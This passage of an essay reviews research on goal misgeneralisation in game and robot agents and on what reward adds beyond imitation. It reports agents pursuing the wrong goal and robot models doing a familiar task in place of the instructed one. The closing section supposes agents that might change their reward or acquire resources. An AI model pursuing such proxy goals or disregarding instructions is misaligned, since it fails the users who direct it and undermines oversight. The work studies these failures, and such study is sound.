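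These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agents also received no description of their goal. An XLand agent is given a description of its goal, which changes from game to game, so a policy of always approaching yellow objects would score poorly. This rules out many substitute goals, but not those that work in every XLand game.

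### What language could add

Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training indicated that the coin mattered more than the end of the level. A pretrained model already has the concept of a coin, so the instruction "get the coin" could make the goal clear without extra training levels. This is the main reason to expect agents like SIMA 2 to pursue the wrong goal less often.

Some evidence suggests that language can help agents identify the intended goal. SIMA 2 found the house described as the colour of a ripe tomato, and in Hill and colleagues' experiment with BERT, pretrained language helped greatly when synonyms replaced familiar nouns. Lampinen and colleagues studied the problem most similar to the ambiguity in the maze with the yellow line. Their agents could choose by any of several equally rewarded features, and explanations largely determined which one they used. Language can therefore select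 among goals that earn the same reward, although these agents had no pretrained language knowledge.

A model can have the right concept and still not act on it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. They also instructed it in the prompt to give the answer once it knew all the values. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples all began with a question, and the model followed that pattern instead of the written instruction.

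### Robots that carry out the old task

Fine-tuning on actions could produce the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have tested this mainly with vision-language-action models for robot arms, often on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. Most scenes come with only one instruction, so a model can succeed by recognising the scene alone.

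*When Vision Overrides Language* tested three models fine-tuned on LIBERO, first with no instruction and then with an instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

| Model | Success, usual instruction | Success, blank instruction | Did the new task when told to | Did the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
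| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The low scores on new tasks partly reflect difficulty, since some involved unfamiliar objects or several steps. The last column is better evidence that the models disregarded the change in instructions, because they skilfully completed a task nobody had asked for. In one group of tasks, when the researchers removed the object that the old task required, average success on the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. In many cases, the robot must have been able to do the new task but reached for the familiar object instead.

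A blank instruction is a less reliable test, because a model that has never seen one may fail for that reason alone. π0 did poorly with a blank instruction, but when given a new instruction, it still carried out the old task 45% of the time.

In the part of LIBERO that has ten tasks in a single scene, however, removing the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.9% to 10.0% and π0.5's from 98.0% to 10.2%, almost exactly the one in ten expected from the limit above. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified π0 averaged 62.5% across LIBERO when every instruction was a generic command such as "do something", but only 5.4% in this part. These models can therefore use instructions when the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

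Two earlier studies found the same tendency to repeat familiar tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and changed other instructions in similar ways. Success fell nearly to zero, and the models still tended to carry out the original action. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters, and the robot moved almost as it had before. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) systematically tests whether a model holds back instead of carrying out a familiar task when an instruction contradicts itself, refers to something absent or requires something physically impossible.

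In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points. It would have made no difference to a model that ignored them, so the researchers go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely. Hou and Zhao also found that the effect depends on which word changes. In their tests, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at new tasks in the same scenes. It succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the instruction named a different object, but in none of 260 attempts when it named a different destination.

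*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found something similar inside the models by tracing how changes to the instruction affect the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions. Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words of direction. They reacted little to rephrasing, which could be a sign of understanding, but they also reacted little to the names of objects that weren't there, which understanding would not explain.

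Some models respond to words for the wrong reasons. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was at the bottom during training, so the model learned to associate "red" with moving down. When the researchers moved the red object to the top, the word and the image favoured different movements. This resembles CoinRun, except that here the model linked the coincidence to a word. Removing the instruction would not expose the error, because the robot's behaviour would still change. In *LA4VLA*, a model moved in clearly different directions when given opposite instructions, but no longer did so reliably when the researchers replaced the image with another view of the same scene.

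### Which view has the better evidence?

The two views are compatible because a model can understand an instruction without its actions depending on it. Pretraining can teach a robot what "tomato sauce" means, while fine-tuning teaches it to always choose the alphabet soup at a particular table. The evidence for better understanding comes mostly from agents that had practised many instructions in each setting, while the evidence for ignored instructions comes mostly from models fine-tuned on scenes with one task each. *LangForce* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 robot tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. SIMA's success rate in No Man's Sky fell by about two-thirds when it was trained without instructions, so instructions mattered far more in its training and tests.

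SIMA 2 probably ignores its instructions less than these robots do, because people gave many different instructions in the same games and some of its rewards were specifically for following them. But pretrained game agents can also ignore instructions, as Game-TARS did when it disregarded the controls in its prompt. A test could settle much of the question by giving SIMA 2 changed instructions in familiar scenes and counting how often it still does the usual thing.

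More varied training data should help, but so far it has helped robots less than a few randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agents. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on one new task from about 4% to 90% by training on that task alone, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from zero to 28%, but only to 4% when they mixed the same five with all 40 original tasks. They used a light form of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, so a larger effort might do better. The guidance method in *When Vision Overrides Language* needs no new demonstrations, but even its stronger version raised π0.5's success on new instructions only from 13.2% to 21.7%.

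Robots may do the task they are given but ignore instructions about how to do it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current models don't reliably follow such instructions, even those designed to follow instructions better. It suggests that the models may use the words mainly to identify which learned task to perform. A game agent that treats "approach the deer quietly" as a label for hunting would have the same problem.

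### Goals that last longer than an instruction

An agent's success at short tasks is weak evidence of what it would pursue over hours or days. Both SIMA agents trained mainly on short, single instructions. SIMA 2's prompt contains the current instruction while it acts, and the user supplies the next one. An agent can do well in this setup without keeping any goal from one instruction to the next.

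The XLand agents' success after a change of goal also suggests that they pursue the goal they are given, since the old goal seems to have had little effect on their later behavior. However, the tasks were simple and their goals were clearly stated. The test also would not have revealed a tendency that the agents had under every goal, such as avoiding places where they might get stuck.

Shah and colleagues show that short episodes can conceal a mistaken goal. In a small grid world, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples and penalized when a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result.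 An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

SIMA 2's longer demonstrations don't fill this gap, because a person chose the steps towards the shelter in ASKA, and Gemini Pro was there to keep track of the rule to do the opposite. A more direct test would give SIMA 2 one standing instruction, such as keeping a campfire burning for an hour, while other requests and attractive objects try to distract it. The instruction could stay in the prompt throughout, so that the agent could not forget it. But SIMA 2's short memory would still complicate the result, because an agent that let the fire go out might have forgotten when it last added wood.

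## Was it reward or imitation that made these agents goal-directed?

The XLand agents and the Adaptive Agent learned to pursue stated goals from reward. Gato and the first SIMA agent learned by copying recorded behaviour. SIMA 2 learned first by copying and then from reward. An agent can therefore learn to follow instructions without reward, but the behaviour it copies already has a purpose. SIMA's recordings came from people trying to do something, and most of Gato's came from agents that had learned from reward.

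A goal-directed agent must at least do something different when the instruction changes and keep working towards the result when the usual method fails. The first SIMA learned to use its instructions from imitation alone, but most of its tasks took less than ten seconds, so its results provide little evidence about persistence.

*SIMA 2* compares the agent's two training stages only on programming, mathematics and science tests, not in games. Better evidence about the effect of reward comes from other projects that measured an agent trained by imitation and then added reward.

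### Rewarding a Minecraft player

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on gameplay videos posted online. These videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid players to record about 2,000 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. They then labelled 70,000 hours of online video with this network and trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

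The policy chopped down trees, hunted animals and swam, but it made little progress in the game. In an hour of play it built an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early requirement for most tools, while experienced players built 5.44. It also had no input for a goal, so nobody could instruct it to build a crafting table.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20. They rewarded the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The results depended on what the agent had first learned by imitation.

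| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Reward per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never reliably collected logs |
| Policy trained on online videos | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| Same policy, with further imitation of early-game videos | About 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The agent with random weights failed because it hardly ever earned a reward. Even when the character is facing a tree, collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step succeeds about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. If imitation has raised that probability to 95%, the policy succeeds about once in 22 attempts, which is often enough for reward to have an effect.

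The best agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. People made diamond pickaxes more often, in 12% of episodes. The agent depended on a penalty for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it got no further than crafting tables, probably because it forgot how to make later items while practising earlier ones.

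Reward thus turned a policy that did a little of everything into one that worked towards a distant item for ten minutes. But the researchers had supplied much of the plan by choosing which items to reward. Like AlphaZero, the finished agent had one goal built into its weights, and it could not take instructions.

### Rewards from human judgement

A few months later, DeepMind tested reward on an agent that did take instructions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) started with an agent trained by imitation in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one person sets tasks for another. People then watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent moved closer to or further from its instructed goal. They made 5.1 million marks in about 365,000 episodes.

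The researchers trained a reward model to give each moment a score $U$ that agreed with these marks. If a person marked progress between times $t$ and $t'$, training raised

$$\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t})\big),$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to time $t$ and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The agent's reward at each step was the change in the score, $r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$. Over an episode these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. An agent therefore gains nothing from picking up a cup and dropping it again and again, as long as each drop lowers the score as much as the pick-up raised it.

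The reward model's score also had to depend on the instruction, so Abramson and colleagues created examples of bad behaviour by pairing some recordings with instructions from other episodes. An agent that put a tissue roll in the bath would look competent in such an example, but it would be doing the wrong task.

On a test in which the agent had to put one object next to another, further imitation stopped helping after about 700,000 updates. Adding reward roughly doubled the success rate. A larger network trained by imitation alone, with 165 million parameters instead of 71 million, did not close the gap. In live sessions, people judged the agent trained with reward successful in 89% of interactions, a little over nine-tenths of the human rate. It also finished faster than the agent trained only by imitation.

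The rewarded agent also benefited from millions of new human judgements, so these gains didn't come from practice alone. Still, they show how much reward may improve an agent that can already follow instructions. The experiment used no language model pretrained on internet text, so language knowledge from such a model can't explain the improvement.

Reward on a narrow set of tasks was much less useful. The researchers rewarded another version of the agent for completing six scripted tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting objects. This version did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave it their own instructions.

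### Adding knowledge and reward separately

Newer Minecraft agents allow a more direct comparison of the effects of knowledge and reward. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model to play with a keyboard and mouse. One version learned only by imitation. Another first learned facts about Minecraft and what things in it look like, and a third also received reinforcement learning. The benchmarks MineStudio and OpenHA consist of short tasks, while LongBench has goals that need many steps.

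| Training | MineStudio | OpenHA | LongBench goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4% | 29.5% | 7.1% |
| With Minecraft knowledge | 65.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| With Minecraft knowledge and reward | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% |

On MineStudio, knowledge and reward each added about 15 percentage points. On OpenHA, reward added 2.4 points, less than half as much as knowledge. Reward did not change the share of long goals reached on LongBench, but LongBench has only 14 tasks, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

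For long goals, changing the surrounding software helped more. Tang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and added a planner that chose suitable subtasks, a memory of verified progress, and checks on whether each subtask was complete. Success on LongBench rose from 10.7% to 25.0%. An agent's apparent persistence may therefore come partly from software that tracks what it still has to do.

Reward had a larger effect in another Minecraft project. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent its goal as a picture taken from a different viewpoint, with the target object outlined. After imitation, the agent succeeded in 7% of tasks on average. Reinforcement learning on about 100,000 generated tasks raised this to 28%. Success at hitting animals with arrows rose from under 1% to 28%.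 The improvement carried over to other simulated worlds and to a small robot car, although the car still hit obstacles and often failed to reach distant targets.

Agents without earlier imitation failed, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. STEVE-1, the Minecraft agent that follows text, also failed when the researchers gave it the same reinforcement training. Reward can help agents that take written instructions, as it did in the Playhouse. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, though, many targets were out of sight at the start, and an agent can work out where to look from a picture with landmarks but usually not from a short phrase.

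### Recovering from mistakes

Imitation has a particular weakness when something goes wrong. Demonstrations mostly show what to do on the way to success, so an agent that strays from that path reaches situations its training didn't cover. Suppose that at each of $T$ steps it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake from which it can't recover. A mistake at step $t$ wastes the remaining $T-t$ steps, and the expected loss is approximately

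$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the agent loses about 20 steps out of 200, but 80 out of 400. If it could recover from each mistake within ten steps, it would lose only about 2 steps out of 200 and 4 out of 400, so recovery matters more as tasks get longer.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested whether reward teaches this kind of recovery. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to control a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a container. One version learned only from demonstrations and stopped improving at about 16,000. The other learned from 140 demonstrations and then from reward for grasping the right object and placing it.

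Under the training conditions, the two versions did about equally well. With unfamiliar objects and tables, the rewarded version did 42.6% better. It had learned to try again after a failed grasp and to follow an object that the researchers moved during the attempt. The imitating version continued without adjusting, and in one example it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

The advantage of training with reward was largest when positions changed, smaller when the objects or instructions were new, and absent when only the appearance of the scene changed. Reward seems to have improved how the robot carried out a task much more than what it could recognise, which is consistent with perception coming mainly from pretraining.

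However, the comparison exaggerates the weakness of imitation in general. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, so they didn't include the mistakes that people make and correct, as SIMA 2's bridge data does. The rewarded robot also learned from its own attempts. Those attempts would have been useful even without a reward if an expert had shown the robot what to do in each situation, as the Adaptive Agent's teacher did early in its training. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that practice helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of reward.

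### Where the agency comes from

These results fit two accounts of pretrained agents. According to one, pretraining supplies knowledge and reward supplies agency. Training on text and images teaches a model what a campfire is, but reward gives it a goal, such as reaching one. The XLand agents are the best evidence that reward can make an agent goal-directed, because they had no purposeful behaviour to copy. The robot that tried again after a failed grasp also fits this account.

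*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can produce broad competence but probably not superhuman ability in many important areas. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They think the shift from agents like AlphaZero to language models sacrificed "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge". They want agents to learn over months or years from the measured consequences of their actions. A language tutor, for example, would receive reward when its student did well in an exam, not when an expert approved of the lesson.

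*SIMA 2* cites this paper in calling for agents that act "with a sense of agency". But Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with what agents can discover, and their argument doesn't depend on imitation leaving an agent without goals. They don't reject human data either. Their example AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, began with about 100,000 human-made proofs before generating 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

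The other account is that the recordings already contain agency, and reward sharpens it. People press keys for a reason, so a network can predict the next key better if it works out what the player is trying to do. Without an instruction, an ideal imitator would mix the behaviour of players with different goals,

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_g p(g\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h,g),$$

where $h$ is the recent history and $p(g\mid h)$ is the probability that a player with that history has goal $g$. Such a policy may look aimless even though every player it copied had an aim. An instruction picks out one term of the sum.

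Baker and colleagues' imitation experiments support this explanation, because training the agent on recordings with a narrower purpose narrowed what it did. They took the policy trained on online videos and trained it further, without reward, on recordings of players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. It then made far more crafting tables and began to make wooden and stone tools.

The penalty for departing from the policy learned by imitation also supports this account. Luo and colleagues' formula for such a penalty implies that if that policy never produces a particular attempt, neither does the policy trained with reward. Reward can make a rare success common, as with the arrows in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but it can't reinforce a success that never happens. This is probably why one of Baker and colleagues' agents could make a furnace but not smelt iron in it.

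"Sharpening" may still be too weak a word for what reward did there. The policy trained on online videos never completed all the steps needed to smelt iron, although the videos included people using furnaces. After further imitation and reinforcement learning, the agent completed them in most episodes. Reward can connect skills that an agent has learned separately, which can let it pursue a goal for longer than before.

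Reward can also come from demonstrations. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), robots learn from demonstrations how to act and how to estimate the number of steps left in a task. That estimate then guides reinforcement learning while the robots practise alone. Practice improved them well beyond the imitation stage, and pretraining on web data made it much more effective.

Imitation better explains how the later agents came to follow instructions. The first SIMA learned to do so without reward. *Lumine* also describes an agent for the game Genshin Impact whose training has no reward stage. The agent learns to act from recorded play, then to follow short instructions, and finally to reason about longer tasks. When Game-TARS ignored the controls in its prompt, ByteDance corrected this by varying the training data. Reward seems to matter more for reliability and recovery, and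 its effect on long goals is uncertain. Imitation isn't always necessary, since the XLand agents learned to pursue goals without it, but they needed a world in which a program could check every goal and produce tasks easy enough for a beginner.

### What the agents can predict about language models

Some lessons from DeepMind's agents carry over to modern language models, though it may be misleading to treat the agents as intermediate cases between AlphaZero and those models. Both kinds of system use the same weights for many goals, which a user states at the time of use. Training on a wide range of tasks then makes it harder for an agent to succeed with one fixed habit. The Playhouse agent rewarded on six scripted tasks illustrates the risk of training on too narrow a range.

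The order of training also matters in both cases. The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes experiments by Chu and colleagues with an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game and a navigation task. Supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorise its training examples, while reinforcement learning helped it cope with changed rules and unfamiliar scenes. But the model needed supervised fine-tuning first so that it would follow instructions and answer in a usable format. Liu and colleagues found that reward had a similar advantage on unfamiliar tasks. The Minecraft agents likewise needed imitation before they could learn from reward.

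DeepMind's experiments also can't show whether reward over much longer periods would produce goals that outlast a single instruction, because their training episodes were short. An XLand episode lasted two minutes, and most of SIMA's instructions took seconds to carry out, whereas the four Gemini 4 Argon agents that defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon in 2026 needed just over 27 hours. Abramson and colleagues also warn that their method may produce short-sighted agents, because people tend to mark immediate progress. An agent might then avoid a step that looks like a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the user's goal.

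The worlds were also closed. An XLand agent could not change how its reward was computed, contact anyone outside the game or acquire resources useful for its next task. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones. That a behaviour did not appear in XLand is therefore weak evidence that a language model with internet access won't develop it.

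The later agents, which most resemble language models, were trained without reward or, in SIMA 2's case, with reward only after extensive imitation. We therefore can't learn from them what happens when developers apply a great deal of reinforcement learning to a model with extensive knowledge. The XLand agents had a great deal of reinforcement learning but no such knowledge, and we can't predict how a system with both would behave by averaging the two kinds of agent.

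Agents that researchers tested before and after adding reward are better evidence on this question than the series as a whole. Google DeepMind could add an important case by testing SIMA 2 at both stages, changing the instructions in familiar scenes and placing obstacles in its way. If reward mainly improves execution, the agent should get past more obstacles but choose the wrong task about as often. If reward also ties the agent's actions more closely to its instructions, it should choose the wrong task less often.
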